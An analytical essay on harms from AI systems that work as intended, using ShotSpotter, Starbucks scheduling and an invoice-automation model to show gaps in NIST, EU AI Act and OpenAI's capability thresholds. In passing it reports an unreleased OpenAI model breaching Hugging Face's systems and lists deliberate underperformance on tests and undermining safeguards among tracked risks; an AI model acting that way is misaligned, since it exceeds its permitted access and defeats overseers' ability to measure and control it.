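# Societal harms from AI that works as intended and has no malicious user

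## What counts as harm from AI that works as intended

An AI system can harm people even when it does exactly what its operator wants and nobody uses it with ill intent. Chicago's gunshot detection system, ShotSpotter, is a well-measured case. Microphones on buildings and lampposts record sounds, machine-learning software picks out those that may be gunfire and locates their source, a human reviewer removes false alarms, and the police send officers there. Between January 2017 and May 2018, the city installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, starting with those with the most gun violence. The system was meant to help officers reach shootings faster, including the many that no resident reports.

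An officer responding to an alert cannot respond to other calls. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used the staggered installation to estimate how this affected people who called 911. Each day, the alerts led to about 70 dispatches and took up about 75 hours of officers' time. For the most urgent of the common call types, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find a free officer (23 percent), officers arrived about two minutes later (13 percent), and an arrest became 9 percent less likely. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with alerts using up police time. The arrival estimate is the least certain because the records lack an arrival time for about 45 percent of calls. The version published under the same title in the *Journal of Human Resources* (Topper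 and Ferrazares 2026) reports almost the same effects for calls unrelated to gunfire (22, 13 and 9 percent).

Nobody in Chicago set out to keep emergency callers waiting, and no sensor had to fail for it to happen. Harm from intended operation is harm of this sort. It has four conditions:

- The system meets its specification.
- The deployer, meaning the organisation or person who puts the system to use (as distinct from the developer who built it), has a purpose that is lawful and not hostile.
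- No user is malicious.
- The harm falls on people other than those who chose to use the system, or on society at large.

Chicago's purpose was lawful, no hostile user was involved, and the callers who waited had not bought the sensors. It is less clear whether the sensors met their specification. The vendor reports 97 percent accuracy across its customers for 2019 to 2021, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has independently tested this figure. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* describes few alerts as demonstrably wrong but many as unproductive, meaning that the police find no evidence of a shot, whether or not someone fired one. A research summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, lists faster police response to gunfire among its findings. If many alerts were false, part of the delay would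 count as malfunction. The rest would still be harm from a system working as intended, because an officer looking for shell casings after a real shot is just as unavailable as one responding to a false alert.

The definition also covers harms from systems that do more good than harm. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a defence of the sensors by their vendor, SoundThinking, cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that they saved about 85 gunshot victims a year. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun victimisation across the city. Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, and according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times for the most urgent calls other than gunshots then improved by 4.2 minutes in the areas that had lost the sensors. SoundThinking objects that this comparison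 sets summer against winter, and that response times also improved by about two minutes in areas that had never had sensors. These objections are good, and the estimate from the staggered installation is much better evidence. Even if the sensors saved 85 people a year, the callers who waited longer were worse off, and a decision about the sensors has to count both effects.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

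Researchers used to divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse is the use of a system by someone who intends harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this division the prevailing approach and argued that it leaves out a great deal.

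Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the ideas of misuse and accident focus only on the last step before the harm, when a person abused the system or the system misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through rules for users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and more careful engineering. So does much of today's safety practice, from tests of trustworthiness properties (qualities such as reliability or security that guidelines ask of a single system) to capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are necessary). Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterexample is the European railway network before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions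 into a general war. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to misuse and accidents as a source of danger from AI. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions. A misuse or an accident might never happen if the malicious user had different motives or the careless engineer had more patience, but a structural risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their examples include workers who lose their jobs because AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour, markets that tip towards monopoly, and the erosion of privacy.

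Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

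Later surveys of AI risk include such dangers under other names. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, list "systemic risks" alongside unreliability and misuse, and include among them the disruption that follows when AI is adopted faster than society can adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread deployment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving "structural" for harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Because such harms often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly provide, DeepMind's strategy focuses on misuse and on misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

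Harm from intended operation overlaps with structural risk, but the two differ. Chicago could have ended its delays alone, by hiring officers or switching the sensors off, so its case is not structural in DeepMind's sense. Competition for reputation may lead researchers to release a model that propagandists then abuse; that harm would have a structural cause but also involve a malicious user. Some possible harms would fit both descriptions, such as gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a fixed list of risks. That seems right, and it is a reason not to define a class of harms by structure.

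### What incident records capture

Hoffmann (2025) found a similar gap by studying cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. CSET's analysts traced the events that led from deployment to harm in each entry, and Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms. Three involve intent: systems designed to harm, misuse of systems against their developers' wishes, and attacks on the systems themselves. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, which include errors and bias as well as breakdowns; failures of human oversight, in which the person who should catch an error lets it through; and integration harm.

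Those first cases were not a random sample, so Hoffmann sorted 200 randomly drawn incidents in the same way. An incident can involve several mechanisms. AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism.

Integration harm is the closest published concept to harm from intended operation. It occurs when a working system that is neither malicious nor under attack does damage as a side effect of the setting in which someone has placed it. Hoffmann's clearest example is the scheduling software that Starbucks was using in 2014. The software predicted how many customers each store would have and allocated shifts to match, which saved the company money. But staff schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that workers could not count on an income or plan the rest of their lives. Hoffmann does not quantify the harm, and judges that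 Starbucks failed to consider its workers' needs rather than wishing them hardship.

ShotSpotter is an example of opportunity cost in the study, since the hours officers spent on alerts were not available for callers. Hoffmann describes the 70 dispatches a day as double the number before deployment. In Topper and Ferrazares's paper, the doubling applies only to gunfire reports that need a rapid response, not to police dispatches in general.

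No existing count shows how common harm from intended operation is. Incident records undercount it, for reasons that Hoffmann sets out. The database depends on journalists, who favour striking cases over everyday ones such as a work rota that changes too often. CSET's method also requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann leaves some harms outside the study because they rarely happen as discrete events, including AI's energy use, the effect on education of relying too much on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Catalogues of predicted risks do not measure how common these harms are either. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks that other publications describe, classes 35 percent of its entries as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional and 30 percent as neither, but "unintentional" includes malfunctions as well as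 the side effects of systems that work as intended.

### Cases at the border

The definition is easy to apply when nobody foresaw the harm, but often somebody did or could have. Starbucks, for example, could have foreseen it by asking its baristas. Hoffmann therefore treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between unforeseeable and deliberate harm, and assumes that a borderline harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses finer distinctions from the law, from most to least culpable: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and accident (something nobody could have expected the person to foresee).

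People dispute whether a known side effect can count as an accident. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" suggests something unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger instead expects reckless deployment by people who want the benefit and leave others to bear much of the risk, and wrote in a reply to a reader, "A known side-effect is not an accident." The post is about existential risk, the danger of human extinction, but its argument also applies to other harms.

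Several readers defended the word "accident". John Wentworth answered that industrial accidents typically come from painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes argued that the word only rules out intent, and noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy, because a war in which two countries' AI systems do as their generals wish, and the crossfire wipes out humanity, would be neither.

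Much of this disagreement is about connotation. Byrnes's concession matters more than the vocabulary for sorting harms. If a deployer knew of a side effect and went ahead anyway, the result still counts as harm from intended operation, as long as the harm was not part of the aim. The deployer's knowledge bears on who should pay. The case would no longer count if the harm were a means to the deployer's goal. For example, if Starbucks had wanted unstable hours in order to drive people to resign, its purpose would have been hostile.

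Harm from a badly chosen objective is harder to classify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts it as an accident, and one could say that Starbucks chose a wrong objective when it optimised staffing costs and ignored stable hours. The harm is an accident if the deployer, on seeing the results, would say that this is not what it wanted, because the specification then failed to capture its aim. If the deployer is content and the objections come from outside, as with Starbucks, the harm is one of intended operation. Amazon's search engine is a less clear case. Hoffmann reports an audit in which popular vaccine-related searches ranked products with misinformation above accurate ones, and classes this as integration harm because the algorithm was promoting popular and relevant goods, as Amazon intended. But a retailer might well reply that a book of conspiracy theories is not what it means by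 "relevant", in which case the ranking was faulty.

The condition on purpose has two parts: a system must work as intended, and its purpose must not be to harm anyone. The second part excludes apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, as well as some targeting systems used in war. These products work as intended, and an army may use the targeting systems lawfully, but they exist to harm someone.

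Five short cases, four from Hoffmann and one from Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, show the conditions at work.

| Case | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm in Arkansas cut disabled people's home-care hours because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy | Outside: AI failure | The system did not meet its specification |
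| The Korean portal Naver allegedly rigged its search results to favour its own services | Outside: harm by design | The alleged purpose was unlawful |
| Users of the forum 4chan made hateful fake recordings of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice software | Outside: misuse | The users were malicious |
| A student has a chatbot do the homework and learns less | Outside | The harm falls on the person who chose to use the system |
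| Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent | Inside | All four conditions hold, unless the change was a mistake or aimed at those outlets |

The student's case changes if a whole generation never acquires the same skills, because the harm then reaches any patients or employers who later depend on those skills but had no part in the choice. The Naver and Google cases look much alike from outside, since in both a change in ranking takes audience away from someone else. They differ only in purpose, which outsiders can rarely see.

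### Why well-meaning deployers cause harm

Deployers can keep causing such harm without ill will because much of it costs them nothing. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A deployer who gets a benefit *b* from a system at a cost *c* will go ahead whenever *b* > *c*. If outsiders bear a further cost *e*, a system whose benefit lies between *c* and *c* + *e* benefits its deployer but is a net loss to society. Chicago spent an estimated $8.9 million a year on ShotSpotter, a figure that did not include the extra minute that a caller waited. Externalities can also be benefits, as when an ambulance reached a gunshot victim sooner.

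*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea of externalities to a range of AI's harmful side effects and adds that even perfect competition among vendors does not account for a risk that nearly all generative systems carry. It also includes deliberate disinformation and cyberattacks, so the concept of externality is broader than harm from intended operation. It explains why the harm persists regardless of anyone's intent.

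US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. Their filings are therefore a rough test of which harms affect a company financially, because harms that cost it nothing should tend to be missing. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. Most of the harms, 1,107, first arose in a system's own outputs or behaviour, 472 in the way people used or encountered it, and 315 in wider systems such as labour markets. The filings disclosed the type of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. The gap also appears within single companies such as Alphabet, which had disclosed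 beforehand the type of risk behind 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

Social system harms only loosely match harm from AI that works as intended, since 64 of the 169 involved disinformation or surveillance, some of it plainly malicious. Allmendinger and colleagues also observed disclosures, not costs, so they cannot rule out that companies bore costs without disclosing them. But the disclosure rate for discrimination and privacy incidents, where an identifiable victim can complain or sue, falls in between, at a little under half. One would expect this order if companies report harm to others when someone can make them pay for it.

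## Why tests of a system's trustworthiness miss these harms

A company that doesn't suffer from a harm could still discover it before deployment if its tests looked for it. Guidelines on trustworthy AI shape many of these tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes a prominent set in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. An excerpt from the guide, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. In Europe, an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements in 2019. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) credits such lists with broadening research well beyond technical performance.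 The table pairs the two lists, though the matches are approximate.

| NIST characteristic | What it means | Nearest EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system fulfils the requirements of its intended use and performs as required, without failure | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Technical robustness and safety |
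| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully | Technical robustness and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with it can learn about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Transparency; accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means | Transparency |
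| Privacy-enhanced | It respects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| None of the seven | | Human agency and oversight |
| None of the seven | | Societal and environmental wellbeing |

NIST defines the first characteristic entirely by the system's own specification. Validation confirms that a system fulfils the requirements of "a specific intended use", and a reliable system performs as required. NIST treats this characteristic as the base for the other six. Security, resilience, transparency and explainability concern how well the system withstands strain and how well people can understand it. Safety, privacy and fairness are more demanding, because a specification can itself be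 dangerous, intrusive or discriminatory. But assessors still apply them to one system at a time. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) makes this shared focus part of its definition of trustworthiness, which covers the capabilities that a system must maintain to function correctly in its context.

### A system that passes every test

Suppose a company installs software that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and approves payment, and then dismisses the ten clerks who used to do this work. The company would save just as much if all ten found better jobs the next day, so any hardship they suffer is a side effect and not a means to its goal. If they do suffer, this is a case of harm from intended operation.

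The software can have all seven of NIST's characteristics. It is valid and reliable if it consistently approves the right invoices. It is secure and resilient if nobody can trick it into paying a false invoice and it recovers quickly from a power cut. The company can publish how the software works and name a manager who answers for its mistakes. NIST's idea of transparency concerns people who interact with a system, which excludes a dismissed clerk. The software can give a reason for each invoice it rejects. Privacy may improve, since fewer people see the accounts.

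Unemployment can damage a person's health, and an assessor could stretch NIST's definition of safety to cover that. But the precautions NIST recommends are simulation, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended function, which the invoice software never does.

A fairness test comes closest to detecting the problem. NIST warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across groups may still worsen existing disparities. If nine of the ten clerks were women and most of the remaining staff were men, an assessor could object on this ground. But the objection concerns who loses a job, and it would no longer apply if the company dismissed men and women in equal proportion.

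A system that scores better on these tests can do more harm. Suppose an early version of the software gets one invoice in 20 wrong, with no sign of which one, so the company keeps clerks to check them all. A later version gets only one in 10,000 wrong, and the company accepts the errors and lets the clerks go. The clerks lose their jobs because the software became more trustworthy by NIST's standards. (A reliable tool can also help employees by making them more productive and worth keeping.) The EU's requirement of human oversight would save few of the clerks' jobs, because a single supervisor with the power to stop payments could satisfy it.

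Paaßen and colleagues describe a related case in which a health insurer uses a score that predicts customers' future illnesses to raise premiums or refuse cover. They argue that a customer could reasonably distrust the score even if independent agencies had certified that it met every requirement, for instance because the insurer would profit from overestimating risks, whether or not it overestimates them. They conclude that some reasons for distrust lie in how a system is used and that better design cannot remove them. That seems right, and even a perfectly accurate score would leave the sickest applicants without affordable cover. But someone could at least see this harm by examining one insurer's use of one score.

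### How small harms add up across adopters

Often even that is impossible, because the harm depends on how many others adopt similar systems. If one company dismisses ten clerks, other employers may soon hire them, but if a thousand companies do the same, ten thousand clerks compete for jobs at firms that are also automating.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what follows. There are a thousand firms, and each gains 10 by adopting a system. The total cost to outsiders is 0.015 times the square of the number of adopters, *n*. Total welfare, meaning all gains minus all costs, is then

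*W*(*n*) = 10*n* − 0.015*n*²

The squared term represents interaction between adopters. For example, the clerks one firm dismisses make it harder for another firm's clerks to find work. Since *n* adopters form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the formula amounts to a harm of 0.015 for each adopter alone plus 0.03 for every pair.

| Adopters | Total gain | Total outside cost | Total welfare | Cost that the last adopter added |
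|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.015 | 9.985 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 0.285 |
| 333 | 3,330 | 1,663 | 1,667 | 9.975 |
| 667 | 6,670 | 6,673 | −3 | 19.995 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | −5,000 | 29.985 |

Welfare peaks at about 333 adopters, where one more adoption harms outsiders as much as it benefits the adopter (10 = 0.03*n*). Beyond 666 adopters, society is worse off than if no firm had adopted. But each firm still gains 10 by adopting and bears none of the harm to outsiders, so all thousand adopt.

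No test of the systems themselves can prevent this. The thousand systems are identical, so a test that depends only on a system's own properties must pass them all or fail them all. Society loses 5,000 if they all pass, and forgoes the 1,667 that the first 333 adoptions would have brought if they all fail. Making the test stricter does not help, because the right decision is to admit some of the systems and reject others identical to them. By Ferrario's criterion, two AI systems of a kind are identical if they perform the same technical function and meet the same trustworthiness criteria to a compatible level. The first and the thousandth adopter therefore run the same system, although the thousandth adoption harms outsiders about 2,000 times as much.

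Measuring real-world outcomes is better than relying on test scores, but it may not be enough. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that trust should depend on outcomes for people and institutions, while today's evaluations measure outputs such as benchmark scores and refusal rates. They note that a system that tests well can still cause "subtle, cumulative harm" once it is in real workflows, and they therefore propose independent certification based on outcomes. But in the model, a certifier who followed the first ten adopters would find an outside cost of 1.5. Scaling that proportionally to a thousand adopters gives 150, a hundredth of the true figure.

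How far this result applies to real systems depends on the model's assumptions. The assumption that outsiders bear the whole cost matters little. If the cost fell evenly on the thousand firms instead, each would bear only a thousandth of the cost its own adoption added, at most 0.03, and would still adopt. Each would then be 5 worse off than if none had adopted.

The assumption that the gain of 10 is new value matters more. If a firm gains partly by taking customers from its rivals, the benefit to society is smaller and the peak comes earlier. The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as lower prices, which would move the peak later. An outside benefit of 5 per adoption would cancel the loss at a thousand adopters and move the peak to 500. Among the costs, months of unemployment are a real loss, while pay that moves from clerks to shareholders is a transfer, which may be unjust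 but does not by itself make society poorer.

The argument depends most on how the harm to outsiders grows as adoption spreads. Suppose that the harm still reached 15,000 at full adoption but rose in proportion to the number of adopters. The first adoption would then do 15 in harm to outsiders, against a gain of 10, and a single assessment that counted this harm could detect the problem. Chicago's gunshot sensors are an example, because the delays to emergency calls were measurable in one city regardless of what other cities did. The argument also fails if the first few adoptions do most of the damage. Once people know that software can imitate any voice, for example, a tenth such program may add little to their doubts about recordings.

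The argument also fails if one organisation can assess the systems' joint effect. A vendor that sold all thousand systems could do this, even though no customer could. The model therefore fits best where many deployers choose independently, buy from different suppliers, and cause harm that grows faster than the number of deployers. Whether a particular harm meets these conditions is an empirical question.

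### Where the guidelines do ask about society

The objection to this argument is that the guidelines also cover effects beyond the system. The EU includes societal and environmental wellbeing among its seven requirements, with the same standing as robustness and privacy. NIST puts its questions about society outside the seven characteristics, in "map", one of its four risk management functions.

NIST's framework covers harm from intended operation. In mapping, an organisation documents what a system is for and whom it might affect, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. NIST tells it to consider negative impacts on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, including foreseeable ones from the system's intended use, and to examine costs that result from the system's functionality as well as from its errors. NIST adds that the communities who may be harmed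 are not always users. A company that followed this guidance fully for the invoice software would record the ten lost jobs.

However, writing the harm down does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The framework is voluntary, and some organisations may choose only parts of it. NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That definition suits risks that the organisation itself bears, but an organisation can readily accept a risk when the harm would fall on outsiders.

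The "measure" function is also narrower than mapping. NIST mentions metrics for social impact in general terms, but its specific items cover validity, safety, security, transparency, explanation, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, not employment. Most of the questions concern the organisation's own system, so the first adopter in the model could truthfully report an outside cost of 0.015. A late adopter might give a better estimate, because NIST wants estimates to draw on past uses of AI in similar contexts, but hundreds of firms would already have adopted by then.

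NIST may also cut some of the American questions about society. According to a notice on the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026.

### How researchers and developers apply them

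Research on trustworthiness has paid much more attention to the system than to society. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. It found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that dealt with it in substance. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43, accountability and explainability in 12, and safety and reliability in only three. Twenty papers considered trust from the standpoint of a system's users and 12 from that of citizens. The review concludes that the field often emphasises technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations.

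This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mehrotra and colleagues used a list of dimensions from an international standard, and none of those they report concerns effects on society at large. In a separate reading of the papers, they found seven themes. One was broader societal implications, which included work on accountability for harms and on public opinion. The search would also have missed a paper on job losses that never used the word "trustworthiness". A result more relevant to practice is that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness. Even where researchers have a concept of societal harm, then, an assessor will often find no tested way to measure it.

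*Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a review, shows the same gap between principle and detail. One of the eight principles it examines is sustainability, defined to include social and economic wellbeing. But when it explains what makes these systems untrustworthy, it points to faulty output: invented facts, toxic language and stereotypes. Its tables of worked examples cover fairness, privacy, interpretability, robustness, safety and truthfulness, but not sustainability.

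Guidance for developers has moved somewhat further. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework for companies whose models many other businesses build on. These developers are well placed to foresee widespread adoption. The January 2025 version expanded the guidance on labour-market disruption, and it advises developers to consult people "whose livelihoods are altered by the use of the system", such as the clerks in the invoice software example.

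The summary of the same guidance gives such harms much less prominence. Barrett and colleagues list six factors there that could make a model's harm significant, severe or catastrophic:

- correlated bias and discrimination
- damage to societal trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures of robustness
- high-impact misuse, such as help with weapons
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people
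- loss of understanding and control of a system

The second of these could arise from systems that work as intended, but the list omits lost work. Barrett and colleagues do take scale seriously, since "correlated" refers to the danger that many deployments of one model fail together. Their summary is less explicit about the combined effects of many deployments that work as intended. A developer who read it quickly would look mainly for faults and malicious users.

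This evidence covers what researchers study and what advisers recommend, but it does not show what companies do when they assess a system. Companies seldom publish such assessments in full. The company filings discussed earlier come closer to showing company practice, and they seldom disclosed the risk of social system harms.

### "Intended purpose" and "serious incident" in the EU AI Act

Unlike a voluntary framework, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is legally binding. Two of its terms determine how far its rules for individual systems reach. One is a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

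Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must identify the foreseeable risks of using a system as intended, not only the risks of malfunction or misuse. But Article 9, which contains this duty, covers only risks that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights and that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The clerks' job losses would fail the second condition even if they met the first, because no redesign could save their jobs while the invoice software still did all their work. In any case, the software would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk employment uses includes systems that recruit, monitor or help dismiss workers, but not systems that simply take over their tasks.

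After deployment, the Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a system that works properly can cause a serious incident. If an emergency caller died because every nearby officer was answering an alert from a sensor, the death could in principle qualify.

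In practice, Chicago's delays would be very hard to report, because the provider's duty begins once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The delays became visible only as averages over many calls, and nobody could show that a particular caller would have got help sooner without the sensors. Many other harms from intended operation, such as lost jobs, writing that grows more alike and a general loss of confidence in recordings, do not count as serious incidents, however large, unless they lead to one of the four listed results.

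Other parts of the Act could help, including its separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to its duties to monitor high-risk systems after they reach the market, which could bring slow harms to light. They also note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. American officials are now working on incident management, but with a narrower idea of harm. In November 2026, NIST published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes its subject as attacks on "super intelligence" (SI) systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", none of which caused the ten clerks to lose their jobs.

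## Why capability thresholds miss them too

Companies that build the most advanced models also test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They use these tests to apply capability thresholds. A threshold has three parts: a way a model could contribute to severe harm, a test for the ability this would require, and a safeguard the developer must add if a model has that ability.

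OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical pathway, in which a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests how much a model helps at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how well it troubleshoots laboratory work. If the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, it reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI will not release the model without safeguards against misuse. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers dangers without ready precedent, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

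Such rules can change what a company does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Eleven days after the announcement, many of Astra's training and evaluation runs were still on hold because they did not yet meet a new security standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was also reacting to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

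No finding about Astra's effect on employment could have triggered these measures, because OpenAI has no threshold for employment. It lacks one partly because of how it chooses which dangers to track.

### OpenAI's five criteria applied to job loss

OpenAI aims the framework at "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk that capability creates meets five criteria. The right-hand column of the table applies these criteria to mass job loss, for which OpenAI has no category.

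| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Would mass job loss meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for the harm | Only in part |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which the damage reaches the bar for severe harm | Probably |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 | Probably not |
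| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it | Probably not |

In this pathway, employers replace staff with a model that does the same work for less, and many of those people stay out of work for months or years. OpenAI requires only that someone can identify such a pathway, not that anyone has observed it.

The danger to jobs is harder to measure from a model's capabilities than the danger of a biological attack. A developer can test how well a model processes invoices or writes software, but the effect on jobs also depends on prices, customer demand and what employers do with their savings. A biological attack also depends on more than a model's ability, since somebody has to want to commit one. But a model that is better at helping novices make weapons is unlikely to make attacks rarer, whereas a model that is better at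 office work can either reduce employment or raise it.

The damage could well be large enough. In an invented example, if four million people each lost a year of work worth $50,000, the loss would be $200 billion. However, OpenAI does not specify how to calculate economic damage, and subtracting employers' savings and customers' lower prices would give a smaller figure, or even a net gain.

Job loss probably fails the "net new" criterion, because recessions, foreign competition and older machines put millions of people out of work long before 2021. But this depends on how one describes the outcome. OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that nobody could previously bring about at the same scale or cost, and no employer in 2021 could have replaced half of its office staff with software within two years. OpenAI also reads the criterion generously for cybersecurity, where the High threshold covers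 models that automate familiar kinds of attack and increase the number of attacks. A developer that wanted to track job loss could probably argue that it meets the criterion.

The last criterion is a more serious obstacle. Job losses build up over years, and governments have ways to soften them. OpenAI treats the problem as one for governments. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) offers to work with policymakers on benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, tax reform, public wealth funds and safety nets that adapt to conditions. Legislatures may never pass such remedies, even if they are feasible. OpenAI also does not insist on certainty, since it justified tracking AI self-improvement partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable". Someone who expected mass unemployment to permanently weaken workers' political influence could make a similar, though speculative,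 case for tracking job loss.

Under the framework, OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it works on better tests and scenarios for them. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. The ability to do most office work would fit OpenAI's description of this list at least as well as some of these do, so the criteria alone do not explain why it is not on the list.

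This second version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it to Astra in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. The plans it has described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, and would not by themselves extend the framework to cover societal harms.

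### Persuasion leaves the framework and returns elsewhere

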